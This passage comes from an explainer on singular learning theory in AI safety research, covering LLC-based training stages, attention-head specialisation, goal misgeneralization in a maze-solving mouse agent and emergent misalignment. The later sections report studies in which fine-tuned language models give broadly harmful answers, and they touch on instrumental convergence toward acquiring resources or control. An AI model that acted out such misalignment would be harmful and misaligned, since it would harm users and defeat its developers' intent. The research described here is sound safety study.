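In the first stage, up to step 1,000, the network learned to predict values near zero, the best guess without using the examples. In the second stage, up to step 40,000, it learned to use the examples. The LLC then fell substantially through the third and fourth stages, until step 320,000, while the network kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on sequences with unusually large inputs. The training loss hardly reflects such a change, because large inputs are rare in training. The result is therefore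 relevant to inner alignment, although the network lost an ability rather than changing a goal.

The network's normalisation layers, which rescale internal signals and multiply each one by a learned weight, plausibly explain part of the fall in the LLC. Many of these weights shrank towards zero during training. If such a weight is exactly zero, the later weights that act on the same signal can vary without changing the output, and each parameter left unused in this way lowers the LLC by ½. The researchers had not penalised large weights, so the shrinkage came from the training process itself. They note that the argument requires weights of exactly zero and that they do not know how much of the fall it explains.

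Falling complexity does not fit easily with the conjecture that transitions in training reflect transitions of the posterior. A Bayesian learner would have preferred a solution with both lower loss and a lower LLC from the start, unless the constant terms in the free energy offset these advantages. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that they would not expect ideal Bayesian learning to start from the more complex solution, and they call a full account of these stages an open problem. The language model's LLC also fell during LM3, as the first half of the induction circuit was forming.

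A stage boundary therefore shows only that the estimated LLC stopped changing for a while. Other measurements are needed to show what the network learned before and after it. A boundary also doesn't establish that the network was near a minimum, where theory defines the LLC, or that the change in degeneracy caused the change in structure. In the preprint's title, degeneracy "drives" development, but the text leaves the causal link to future work, and a later version of the title drops "drives".

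### Measuring one attention head at a time

An LLC for the whole network cannot show which part is changing. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) therefore restricts the measurement to chosen weights, chosen data or both. The refined LLC is the same volume exponent as the ordinary one, but with all other weights frozen and the loss computed only on the chosen data. The researchers restricted the sampler in the same way.

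They applied it to each of the 16 attention heads in the language model from the stages study. To find out independently what each head does, they ablated it, removing its specific contribution by replacing its output with its average value. They then collected the tokens whose predictions worsened most. Two heads attended to the previous token, one attended to the current token, and two were induction heads. The other 11 mainly predicted multigrams (n-grams and skip n-grams).

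The heads' LLC curves were similar early in training but diverged later, and heads of the same type tended to have curves of similar shape. Standard clustering methods sorted the curves into groups that matched the types. This match is limited evidence, since there were only eight curves per layer and the researchers chose the number of groups by eye. The groups fitted to one run also carried over to three others with a few heads misplaced, which is stronger evidence.

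In the second layer, heads with a low LLC at the end of training mostly followed simple rules, such as induction or matching brackets, while those with a high LLC had memorised more multigrams. Skalse and Murfet have disagreed over whether a small λ goes with a simple function. In these heads it roughly did, but the evidence comes from a few components in one small architecture.

The two induction heads had almost the same LLC on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher LLC on computer code. The researchers predicted that this head specialised in patterns common in code. Ablations supported this, as the predictions that worsened most without this head involved more punctuation and special characters than those that worsened most without the other. The LLC curves for code also suggested that the two heads had formed several thousand steps apart, which further ablations confirmed.

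Data refinement also led Wang and colleagues to a circuit that nobody had described before. To study what happened to simple multigrams once the two layers began to work together, they used the predictions of a one-layer transformer as the data, since that network can learn only the simpler patterns. Around LM3, the LLC on these data began to fall relative to the LLC on ordinary text in all the heads. The drop was especially large in the first-layer multigram heads, which was surprising because ablations indicated that these heads predicted multigrams throughout training.

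The researchers suspected that these heads were giving up simple multigrams to supply information to the second layer. Three other kinds of evidence supported this:

- **Changing roles.** At step 8,500, one first-layer head helped to complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transformation". By the end of training, it mainly supported bracket matching. The task of predicting "ago" after a length of time moved from a first-layer head to a second-layer one.
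- **Stronger connections.** During LM4, the second-layer multigram heads came to read more from the channels that the first-layer multigram heads write to.
- **Targeted ablation.** The researchers disabled the first-layer multigram heads, but only as inputs to the second-layer head that matches brackets. Late in training, this raised the loss on nested brackets. It had little effect on brackets that were not nested.

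They named this arrangement the multigram circuit. The refined LLC indicated which heads to examine and roughly when they changed, but identifying what had changed required ablations, attention patterns and example texts.

Methods that need less compute than the LLC revealed some of the same structure. The sum of the loss's second derivatives revealed two of the first three stage boundaries, though its curves were noisier than the LLC's. Ablation separated most types of head, and one version ranked the heads at the end of training in nearly the same order as the LLC did. The LLC distinguished the code-oriented induction head more clearly, while ablation more clearly showed that one multigram head had behaved unusually for much of training.

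Wang and colleagues also found the stages less stable than the original study suggested. In some additional runs, the LLC of the whole network never fell, so LM3 was missing, although the LLCs of the multigram heads still began to fall after LM2. When they measured the original network on other data sets, LM3 started about 1,000 steps earlier on some and flattened out on others. They thought the most likely cause was a change in the sampler's settings, which had raised nβ, the sampler's weight on the loss, from 23 to 30. If so, the stage boundary depends on this setting and is at best approximate.

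### Brackets in a billion-parameter model

It was unclear whether these findings carry over to large models, because no large model had both LLC measurements and an independently identified circuit. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, supplied both for Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model with 154 public checkpoints. The model's task was to close nested brackets of several types, so that after "( [" the next closing bracket must be "]".

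Pythia-1B learned to match brackets only partly and gradually. With four bracket types, its top prediction was the correct closing bracket about 60% of the time. This understates its ability, because 77% of its errors were opening brackets, which are often legal continuations. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranked the correct one first at 86% of positions.

The researchers found the circuit using only interventions. Of the model's 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 blocks of neurons), 26 helped encode the brackets, track which were open, read off the required type or produce the answer. Erasing the part of the internal signals that tracks open brackets cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%. Erasing random parts of the same size left it between 58.4% and 62.6%.

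In the geometric measurements, the usual LLC sampler with standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions. When the term that pulls weights back toward their trained values was strong enough to prevent this, it alone determined the samples. Ji and colleagues therefore restricted their samples to a region where the predictions stayed nearly the same.

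Inside that region, the loss was almost exactly quadratic. When the researchers moved the weights by 2.5% of their typical size, ordinary curvature predicted the average loss to within 0.04%. The fourth-order terms, which could reveal degeneracy that second derivatives miss, typically changed an LLC-type estimate by only about 0.03%. The estimate then amounts to a count of constrained directions, and a direction counts almost fully only if its curvature is well above a threshold. The weight given to the loss and the typical size of the disturbance set this threshold. Pythia-1B's curvatures had no gap between large and negligible values, so the count kept growing as the researchers lowered the threshold. This fits Vaintrob's argument that measured values of λ reflect the scale of the measurement more than exact singularities.

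Ji and colleagues then tested whether a component's geometry and its causal importance changed together during training. They measured importance by how much the model's predictions changed when they set the component's output to zero. The correlations below are medians over all 144 components. They compare changes between consecutive checkpoints, after adjusting for overall loss, weight scale and training step.

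| Measure of a component | Correlation with its own importance | Correlation with the median importance of all components |
|---|---|---|
| Total curvature | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Number of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Sensitivity to rescaling its output | 0.97 | 0.12 |

Total curvature, the first measure, tracks a component's importance mainly because both follow a trend shared with the rest of the model. The near-perfect result for sensitivity to rescaling supports singular learning theory less than it seems to, because slightly reducing a component's output is itself a mild form of ablation.

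The number of constrained directions is the closest of the three to the LLC, and it is specific to the component. But it tracked importance worst inside the circuit, where tracking it matters most. Its correlation with importance was 0.09 for the 26 components inside the circuit, compared with 0.47 for the 118 outside it. According to Ji and colleagues, a circuit component grows in importance by responding more strongly along directions that are already constrained, so the number of such directions barely changes.

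Redundancy caused another failure. The eight heads in the first layer can partly replace one another, so disabling them all does much more damage than disabling each one separately would suggest. Changes in their summed curvature correlated at 0.71 with changes in the sum of the separate effects, but at only 0.03 with changes in the effect of disabling all eight together. Developers checking whether a dangerous ability is forming would care about the joint effect.

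At the final checkpoint, ranking all 144 components by their estimated LLCs gave an order similar to ranking them by causal importance, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation was only 0.16 on brackets in natural text, although the researchers had not identified the circuit for such text. They also list the use of one model and one synthetic task as limitations. They did not divide training into stages, so the study does not show whether LLC plateaus mark the formation of circuits at this scale.

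Ji and colleagues still consider such measurements useful, because researchers can repeat them automatically for every component and checkpoint but have to work out circuits one task at a time. But Ji and colleagues say that geometry alone cannot identify which computation has changed. They could compare their measurements with the bracket circuit only because they had chosen a task with a known algorithm.

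### Intervening on a stage

The studies above only observe training. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) also altered its course, without using singular learning theory. They are a different team from the one that studied the toy model of superposition, and include Naomi Saphra, whom the 2023 proposal had credited with much the same idea.

Chen and colleagues trained versions of BERT, a 12-layer language model that learns to fill in missing words. Earlier work had found that some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. They tracked this syntactic attention structure by measuring how accurately attention patterns predicted the grammatical dependencies between words. They tested grammatical ability separately, using pairs of sentences in which only one sentence is acceptable.

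Between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, the loss dropped steeply in every run. The attention structure appeared abruptly at the start of the drop, and grammatical ability began to improve sharply only afterward. These abrupt changes are better evidence for sudden transitions than the language model's long stages, and they come from a larger network. A measure of complexity unrelated to the LLC also rose between the two events, after falling for most of the earlier training.

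The order of events does not prove that the attention structure produced the ability. In fact, runs with more of the structure were not better at grammar. To test for a causal link, the researchers added a term to the training loss:

L = L_BERT + κ · (attention between grammatically related words)

A positive κ suppresses the structure and a negative one promotes it. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps.

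| Training | Loss | Grammar accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% |
| Structure promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Structure suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

The sharp improvement in grammar never came when the structure was suppressed throughout training. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for complex grammatical abilities. But the penalty used to suppress it also discourages attention to closely related words in general, so it may have done other damage. Promoting the structure did not improve grammar and made the model considerably worse overall.

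The penalty's effect also depended on when the researchers lifted it, and a difference of a few thousand steps could change the result considerably. Without the structure, the model switched to an alternative strategy at about 6,000 steps. If the researchers lifted the penalty well before then, the structure still formed, and sooner than usual. If they lifted it well after, the structure never formed suddenly. Lifting it during the switch produced the worst models. The benefit of brief suppression was small and lost its statistical significance in longer runs.

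Chen and colleagues changed whether a structure formed and observed the effect on the ability that normally follows it. The LLC studies lack this kind of evidence. Chen and colleagues could intervene because linguists had already described grammatical relations in enough detail for a penalty to target them, whereas the LLC is meant to reveal structures that nobody has described yet.

All four studies examine abilities rather than goals. Their networks predict words or numbers, and they develop abilities such as copying a repeated name, closing a bracket or recognising a grammatical sentence. The comparable abilities in the coin game are jumping and dodging, which the agent kept when the coin moved. To repeat the BERT experiment on the agent's tendency to go right, researchers would first need a measure of that tendency inside the network.

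## Whether goals form in stages

The programme has come closest to studying goals in an experiment where a simulated mouse learns to find cheese. The cheese is usually in the same place, like the coin in the coin game, so the mouse can earn much of the reward by going to that place instead of seeking the cheese. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended the free energy formula to reinforcement learning, then tracked the LLC while the mouse's policy changed.

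### Regret in place of loss

Singular learning theory does not extend directly to reinforcement learning, for two reasons. The agent receives rewards instead of correct answers, so there is no probability of the data to use in Bayes' rule. The agent's actions also affect what it experiences, so its examples are not independent draws from one distribution.

Elliott and colleagues replace the loss with regret, the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward a policy earns:

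G(w) = R_max − R(w)

R(w) is the average return of the policy with parameters w. The return is the total reward in an episode, with later rewards counting for less. A principle from control theory converts regret to probability, with probability falling exponentially as regret rises. After n episodes, a policy's weight in the posterior is therefore multiplied by about exp(−nG(w)), where G(w) is its regret.

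The learner has to estimate G(w) from episodes that earlier versions of the agent produced. A trajectory τ is the full record of one episode. Its regret g(τ) is the best average return from its starting state minus the return it actually brought. If policy wᵢ produced trajectory τᵢ, the estimated regret of another policy w is

Gₙ(w) = (1/n) · Σ [q(τᵢ | w) / q(τᵢ | wᵢ)] · g(τᵢ)

where q(τ | w) is the probability that w produces τ. Suppose the old policy took each of two actions with probability 0.5, and w would take each with probability 0.8. The ratio is 0.64/0.25, so this trajectory counts 2.56 times. The environment's own probabilities cancel in the ratio, so the learner doesn't need to know them. The result is a generalized posterior:

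p(w | data) ∝ φ(w) · exp(−n Gₙ(w))

This posterior over policies has the same form as the ordinary posterior, but rewards have no natural unit. Doubling every reward doubles n Gₙ(w), which sharpens the posterior about as much as doubling the number of episodes. The sample size at which the posterior switches policies therefore depends partly on how the designer scaled the reward.

For a small region around an optimal policy w₀, Elliott and colleagues proved that the free energy is

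Fₙ = n Gₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + Oₚ(1)

This is Watanabe's formula with regret in place of loss, so it implies the same trade-off, in which more complex policies with lower regret replace simple ones with high regret as experience accumulates. Elliott and colleagues predicted the same order in ordinary training, with the LLC rising whenever regret drops.

The theorem's main condition is that no possible trajectory has a higher return than the best average return from its starting state. Random outcomes usually violate this condition. For example, if the best action wins a prize of 1 half the time, the best average is 0.5, and every win exceeds it. The theorem therefore applies almost only to environments where each action has a fixed result, although the starting state may be random. A language model generating text can meet the condition because each token it chooses is simply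 added to the text, but unpredictable replies from a user or a tool would usually violate it. Elliott and colleagues have corrected an error that Edmund Lau found in the original wording of this condition.

Suboptimal policies, which include every stage before the last, must meet a further condition, the counterpart of Watanabe's relatively finite variance with regret in place of loss. Optimal policies meet it automatically, but researchers have to check it for the others, so Elliott and colleagues describe their account of stages as conditional.

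The network in their experiment also doesn't quite meet the theorem's assumptions. It uses ReLUs, which are not analytic. The theorem also assumes that the model contains an optimal policy, but the network can only approach one because it never gives an action a probability of exactly zero.

### The mouse's policies

The mouse moves up, down, left or right on an open grid of 11 × 11 squares. An episode ends when the mouse reaches the cheese, which earns a reward of 1, or when time runs out. With probability 1 − α the cheese is in the top-left corner, and otherwise it is equally likely to be in any square. Reaching the cheese in T steps is worth γ^(T−1), where γ is the discount factor, so at γ = 0.98, cheese ten steps away is worth about 0.83. The policy is a network with 15 convolutional layers. Since the mouse and cheese have only 14,520 possible arrangements, the researchers could compute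 the regret exactly.

They found that training moved through a few recognisable policies. They assigned a network to one of these policies when the distance between the network's action probabilities and the policy's was at most 15% of the largest possible distance.

| Policy | Behaviour | Mean LLC estimate (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| π1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 (6) |
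| π2a | Takes a shortest path to the top-left corner, wherever the cheese is | Not reported |
| π2b | Takes a shortest path to the corner, through the cheese if possible | 126 (47) |
| π3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 (85) |

The researchers trained networks in 12 settings, combining α = 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 with γ = 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, and repeated each with 14 or 15 random seeds. The typical run reached π1 early, stayed there for a long time, moved fairly quickly to π2b, paused again and then moved to π3.

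Some runs skipped the middle stage. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.6 or 0.7, the mouse went straight from π1 to π3. With γ = 0.98 and α = 0.7, some runs skipped π2b and others did not, although they differed only in their random seeds. Two runs can therefore reach the same final policy even if only one of them learned a corner-seeking policy first.

A simple formula fitted the number of updates between π1 and π2b, with an error of at most 9.1%:

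updates ≈ −180 + 688α + 15.1/(1 − γ)

At α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, the formula gives about 990 updates. It is fitted to these runs rather than derived from the theory. Elliott and colleagues had reasoned that a larger α gives the mouse more incentive to leave π1, but in the formula a larger α delays the move to π2b.

The theory does not predict this timing. If the gap in regret between π1 and π2b is around 0.1, the critical sample size calculated from the LLC estimates in the table is about 9,000 episodes, fewer than the 9,600 parallel games used for a single update. Elliott and colleagues claim only a qualitative match between training and the posterior, and list the precise relationship as an open problem.

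### What the LLC measured

The LLC estimates in the table come from 25 runs at α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, a setting the researchers chose because it most often produced both later transitions. All three stages appeared in 23 of the runs. At each transition, the estimate rose rapidly while the regret fell. Levine wants theorists to explain this pattern of "opposing staircases" for deep linear networks, and these runs show it in a network that learns from reward. The pattern also fits the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis.

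The size of the estimates is harder to interpret because regret has a maximum. The sampler used nβ = 1,000, so an estimate of 329 means that disturbing the network's parameters lowered the mouse's average return by 0.33, out of a maximum below 1. This is a large drop for a measurement meant to describe the parameters immediately around a solution. A policy that already performs badly also has less return left to lose, so its estimate can't rise as high. Part of the rise from 28 to 329 could come from this limit.

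Elliott and colleagues tuned the sampler so that disturbed networks would not spend most of their time performing like generic ones. They also rejected the hypothesis that the LLC was just a linear function of regret (p ≈ 0.0001). This does not rule out a ceiling, because a ceiling could also produce a nonlinear relationship.

It is also unclear what an LLC means at π1 or π2b, because the theory defines it only at a local minimum, and neither policy is a local minimum among all possible policies. When the cheese is immediately to the mouse's right, both policies miss it, and even a slightly higher probability of moving right would lower the regret. It may be hard to change the network this way without affecting its other moves, but training eventually makes this change, so the plateaus may lie near saddle points or on very gentle slopes.

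In every run, the LLC gradually fell during the last stage, although the policy and its regret hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues think training was producing simpler representations of the same policy. The weights as a whole grew throughout training, so shrinking weights cannot explain the fall. The LLC can therefore change without any change in what the mouse pursues.

### When training never contradicts the corner

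In the runs that passed through π2b, the corner-seeking policy was a temporary stage. Elliott and colleagues point out that stopping their illustrated run after about 2,000 updates would have left a mouse that ignores much of the cheese its designer wanted it to find. Further training corrected this because the cheese appeared at a random location in at least 40% of episodes, and the corner-seeking policy lost reward in many of them.

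The mouse can keep heading for the corner much longer when few levels require different behaviour for reaching the corner and reaching the cheese. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of such levels in the original version of the task, which used mazes with inner walls. With standard training, the mouse still headed for the corner at the end of training unless this share reached about 10%. In a related task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough.

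The trade-off between regret and complexity offers the same explanation here as for a coin that is rarely moved. If no level is worth more than 1, a policy that fails in only a share α of levels has a regret of at most α, so a small α delays the switch to a more complex policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues have a simpler explanation that doesn't involve complexity. Any training method that stops within ε of the best average return may end with the wrong policy if α is no larger than ε. Their theorem shows only that this can happen, not why training would produce the corner-seeking policy rather than one of the many others equally close to the best return. The LLC might explain that.

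At α = 0, every training episode has the cheese in the corner. π2a, π2b and π3 then all have zero regret, so more training of the same kind does not push the agent away from the corner-seeking policies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that standard training produced corner-seeking agents in this case. They also tried methods that search for levels where the agent has high regret and train on those. At α = 0, these methods could not help unless they could move the cheese out of the corner by editing levels.

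This case is closest to the original question of inner alignment because both objectives earn the same reward. When two policies have equal regret, the theory predicts that the posterior will favour the one with the smaller LLC, as *Patterning* states for equal loss. If ordinary training follows the same rule, the corner-seeking policy should have a smaller LLC than the cheese-seeking one when only corner episodes count.

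Elliott and colleagues have not established whether it does. They estimated the LLC with α = 0, but only for networks they had trained with other values of α. The estimated LLC often spiked or suddenly changed slope when the policy changed from π2b to π3, even though both policies have zero regret in corner episodes. Within each stage, however, the estimates varied far more than before, both during a run and between runs, and the researchers did not rank the two policies. They suggested that better sampler settings might reduce the variation.

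Even a clear ranking would be indirect evidence. The corner-seeking networks in this comparison had trained with scattered cheese and were moving toward π3, so they may differ internally from networks that never saw cheese outside the corner. The measurement also distinguishes the two policies poorly. When regret is measured only on episodes with cheese in the corner, the sampler can perturb a cheese-seeking network so that it no longer finds cheese elsewhere, without changing the regret. A direct test would train many networks at α = 0, sort them by how they respond when the cheese is moved, and compare their LLCs. If nearly all of them seek the corner, researchers would also need a way to build cheese-seeking networks for comparison.

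### Is a corner-seeking policy a goal?

Elliott and colleagues define their stages by the probabilities of actions. The definition of π2a requires only that the mouse never moves right or down or walks into a wall. On an open grid, such a mouse always reaches the top-left corner, but its network does not need to represent the corner as a destination, because a habit of moving up and left could produce the same behaviour.

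The original mazes provide better evidence for a goal. Inner walls sometimes force a mouse to move right or down on its way to the top-left corner, so a mouse that gets there reliably must do more than move up and left. Removing the walls made it easy to compute the regret and identify the stages, but it removed the situations that could have distinguished a goal from a habit. Even for the mazes, Abdel Sadek and colleagues say only that agents behave "as if" they were pursuing the corner.

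π2b is harder still to describe as the pursuit of a corner. The episode ends when the mouse touches the cheese, so a mouse that wanted only to reach the corner would have a reason to avoid the cheese on the way. π2b does the opposite and chooses a route through the cheese if one exists. Another description fits equally well: the mouse seeks cheese but has not yet learned to move right or down to get it. On that reading, the transition to π3 adds an ability, and the goal does not change.

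An infrequent fourth stage supports this reading. In some runs, the mouse behaved optimally if the cheese was above it, below it or to its left, but still never moved right. (The other version of this stage has the directions exchanged.) In these runs, the mouse seems to learn to use one direction after another.

Elliott and colleagues favour the view that a transition in training can replace the underlying algorithm, whereas on what they call the standard view, later policies refine and extend earlier ones. The sequence from π1 to π3 is compatible with both views. To decide between them, researchers would have to examine the networks' internals to see whether the part that guides the mouse to the corner survives in π3. Elliott and colleagues suggest measuring the LLC of individual layers, as Wang and colleagues did for attention heads, which could reveal changes that are not visible in the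 policy.

Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralization provides another test. It compares explanations of an agent's path with and without a goal, so applying it at each stage could show when explaining the mouse's behaviour starts to require a goal. π1 would probably fail the test, because the mouse moves at random between two directions and does not respond to the cheese.

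Elliott and colleagues also apply the trade-off to instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would all find it useful to acquire resources or control. They suggest that a general policy of acquiring resources might be simpler to represent than many policies tailored to different environments. If so, the posterior could favour the general policy even when it earns somewhat less reward. The mouse has no resources to acquire, so the experiment provides no evidence for or against this.

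### Sudden misalignment in language models

Language models are a second place to look for abrupt changes in what a system pursues. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, leads a model to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Edward Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that this change can be abrupt. They froze the model and trained only a rank-1 LoRA adapter, a very small add-on that changes a weight matrix by the product of two vectors. The adapter has so few trainable parameters that they could watch for a sudden turn in the direction of these vectors.

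A later attempt to reproduce the result failed. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a language model with 14 billion parameters on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. To detect turns, they compared the adapter's position at each step with its positions five steps earlier and five steps later. This measure spiked near step 200 of the first phase, but the spike did not coincide with the rise in harmful answers and did not recur in the later phases. The adapter's direction kept oscillating whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

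Rao and colleagues compared a spike in the rank-1 adapter with misalignment rates from a larger adapter, so the comparison is flawed. Their study shows more convincingly how easily training data can produce misleading results. At first, 40 examples of safe advice seemed enough to realign the model, and later training on risky advice could not misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the realigned model again.

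Other studies disagree about how abrupt the change is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They compared each model with a copy trained on secure code, to separate emergent misalignment from the damage that any fine-tuning can do. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, alignment hardly changed until step 8 of 40 and then deteriorated sharply. By step 8, the model had learned 93% of the coding task.

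In the runs that became misaligned, the models had learned 93% of the task on average by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. This order resembles the maze, where a later transition follows a long period of apparently stable behaviour. But the whole process took about 40 updates, with a checkpoint only every few steps, so a change spread over several updates would also look sudden. Timing also varied between runs of the same model. Qwen3-235B's last safe checkpoint was at step 24 with one random seed and step 12 with the other.

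In contrast, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment mostly grew steadily as the training loss fell. They also varied the learning rate schedule to see if training could produce a model that fitted the narrow harmful data equally well without becoming broadly misaligned. Every schedule produced about the same amount of misalignment at a given training loss, so none produced such a model, though one might still exist.

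Different kinds of misbehaviour may also appear at different times, which a single overall score for misalignment would not show. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Arnold and Lörch found in 2025 that a model's style and persona changed first and its alignment deteriorated last. Alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total change in behaviour. The workshop paper *Emergent Misalignment* reports a similar delay in a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on medical data. The model's tendency to hallucinate rose sharply early in fine-tuning, before malicious behaviour appeared.

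The scoring method can make a change look more abrupt than it is. Rao and colleagues count an answer as misaligned only if a judge model scores it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The share of answers below 30 may jump even if average scores fall smoothly. The maze experiment does not have this problem, because it measures regret, which is exact and continuous. The scores also measure how harmful the answers are, and a model can give harmful answers to many questions without pursuing any consistent goal.

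As of early December 2026, no study appears to have tracked the LLC through the onset of emergent misalignment. Rao and colleagues tracked gradient size and the adapter's direction, neither of which measures complexity. The earlier attempt to estimate λ along a persona direction was inconclusive.

An LLC measurement could nevertheless test whether the theory explains one finding about broad misalignment. As Zhang and colleagues recount, Anna Soligo and colleagues found that training reaches broad misalignment more easily than misbehaviour confined to the narrow task, and that broad misalignment is more stable once reached. If the theory explains this finding, a broadly misaligned model should have a smaller LLC on the fine-tuning data than a narrowly misaligned one with the same loss. The maze experiment left this comparison unresolved at α = 0.

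## Changing the training data to change what is learned

The LLC of a solution depends on the training data. If training favors the solution with the smaller LLC when two have equal loss, developers could look for data that make the unwanted solution more complex or the intended one simpler. In 2025, researchers at Timaeus began trying to influence what forms during training as well as detect it. They first needed to measure how each piece of data affects each part of a network.

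### Susceptibilities

This measurement, introduced in *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025), comes from physics, where magnetic susceptibility is how strongly a material's magnetisation responds to an external field. In the neural network version, a small change in the training data replaces the field, and the average of some quantity φ(w) over the local posterior replaces the magnetisation. The local posterior is a distribution over weights w near those of the trained network, which researchers also sample to estimate the LLC.

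Let q be the training distribution and q′ another source of data. Mixing in a small share h of the new source gives q_h = (1 − h)q + hq′. The susceptibility of φ to this change is

χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩_h / dh, evaluated at h = 0

where ⟨φ⟩_h is the posterior average of φ for the mixed data. Baker and colleagues showed that this derivative equals a covariance:

χ = −Cov[φ, ΔL], with ΔL(w) = L′(w) − L(w)

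L and L′ are the losses on the old and new sources. The covariance is over the posterior for the original data, so estimating it doesn't require retraining the network. Mixing in the new source multiplies the posterior weight of each setting w by a factor proportional to exp(−nβhΔL(w)). Settings that do relatively badly on the new source lose weight, so if φ tends to be high at those settings, its average falls.

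To study one component, such as an attention head, Baker and colleagues let φ be the rise in the original loss when only that component's weights move. Suppose the training data are half prose and half code, and the sampler returns four settings of one head's weights. (A real estimate needs far more.)

| Sample | Rise in loss on prose | Rise in loss on code | φ (rise on the mix) | ΔL for code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
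| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The last column leaves out a constant that does not affect the covariance. The mean of φ is 0.05, the mean of ΔL is 0.03 and the mean of their product is 0.0023, so the covariance is 0.0023 − 0.0015 = 0.0008. The head's susceptibility to code is therefore −0.0008, and the same calculation gives +0.0008 for prose. With nβ = 30, a share h = 0.1 of extra code should change the average of φ by 30 × 0.1 × (−0.0008) = −0.0024. Exact reweighting of the four samples also lowers the average by this amount, from 0.0500 to 0.0476.

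Baker and colleagues interpret a negative value as evidence that the component helps predict the data in question, and a positive value as evidence that it suppresses them. But the signs are relative. In the example, disturbing the head also raises the loss on prose, so the head helps predict prose too, but less than it helps predict code.

They also describe the susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the LLC. This is only approximately right, because φ is still defined by the loss on the original mix, while an LLC for the new mix would use the new loss. In the example, the average of φ falls, but the LLC estimate for the new mix rises slightly, from 1.50 to 1.51.

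### Reading structure from the responses

Baker and colleagues tested the method on the two-layer language model from the stages study, whose induction circuit was already known. They took 20,000 tokens from each source of text and measured how each of the model's 16 heads responded to extra weight on individual tokens in context. They then looked for the main directions in which the responses varied.

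The first direction accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. All the heads shared it, and it mostly separated the beginnings of words from their ends. The second direction accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the five heads of the induction circuit from the other 11, as earlier ablations had. In the data, this direction separated repeated sequences from word endings. The division appeared in all four training runs, which is good evidence that this small share of the variation was not noise.

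The susceptibilities correlated very little with a token's loss or with the effect of ablating a head, so they carry different information. But they depend on the sampler, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of its settings is poorly understood. Ji and colleagues found that standard sampling moved the weights too far in Pythia-1B, and the same problem could affect susceptibilities in large models.

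Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, looked for structure that nobody had specified in advance. For each of 780,000 tokens in context, they computed a list of susceptibilities, one per attention head, in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. They then linked tokens with similar lists and found 510 clusters, groups of tokens with many links inside and few leading out.

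The clusters follow a token's function more closely than its identity. An asterisk that means multiplication belongs to different clusters from one that marks italics, while "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject share a cluster. Gordon and colleagues explain this by expanding each token's susceptibilities in patterns of the data, which they call modes:

χ_xy = Σ s_αβ(xy) · χ_αβ − χ̄

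Here s_αβ(xy) measures how much a pair of modes accounts for token y following context x. It depends only on the data. χ_αβ is the network's response to that pair of modes, and χ̄ is a constant that makes the average zero. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore have similar susceptibilities. Computing the modes would require the true distribution of text, so the link between particular clusters and particular modes remains a hypothesis.

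The researchers checked the clusters in three ways:

- They read a random sample of 30 clusters. In most of these, a single theme described more than 90% of the tokens.
- They compared the clusters with features found by sparse autoencoders, a standard tool that breaks a network's internal signals into interpretable parts. They found a matching feature for 259 clusters (50.8%), though the features came from a larger model, Pythia-70M.
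- They recomputed the susceptibilities in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The clusters still held together much better than random sets of tokens.

These checks show that the clusters are meaningful patterns in text to which several models respond, but not which computation produces each response. Clustering the larger models directly gave fewer clusters, between 241 and 358, possibly because sampling is harder in larger parameter spaces. The patterns are mostly grammar, punctuation, code and mathematical notation, which are not much like objectives.

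### From measurement to intervention

In *Patterning*, George Wang and Daniel Murfet use the same measurements in reverse. They start from a desired change in the network and calculate which change in the data should produce it:

1. **Measure.** Sample the posterior around a trained network and compute a matrix χ of susceptibilities, with a row for each quantity to control and a column for each training example. A small change dh in the weights of the examples then changes the averages by dμ = χ dh, leaving out a constant factor.
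2. **Invert.** Choose a target dμ and compute dh = χ†dμ. The matrix χ† is the pseudoinverse of χ, which gives the smallest reweighting that reaches the target or comes as close as possible.
3. **Reweight.** Multiply the loss on each example by its new weight and train a new network from the start.

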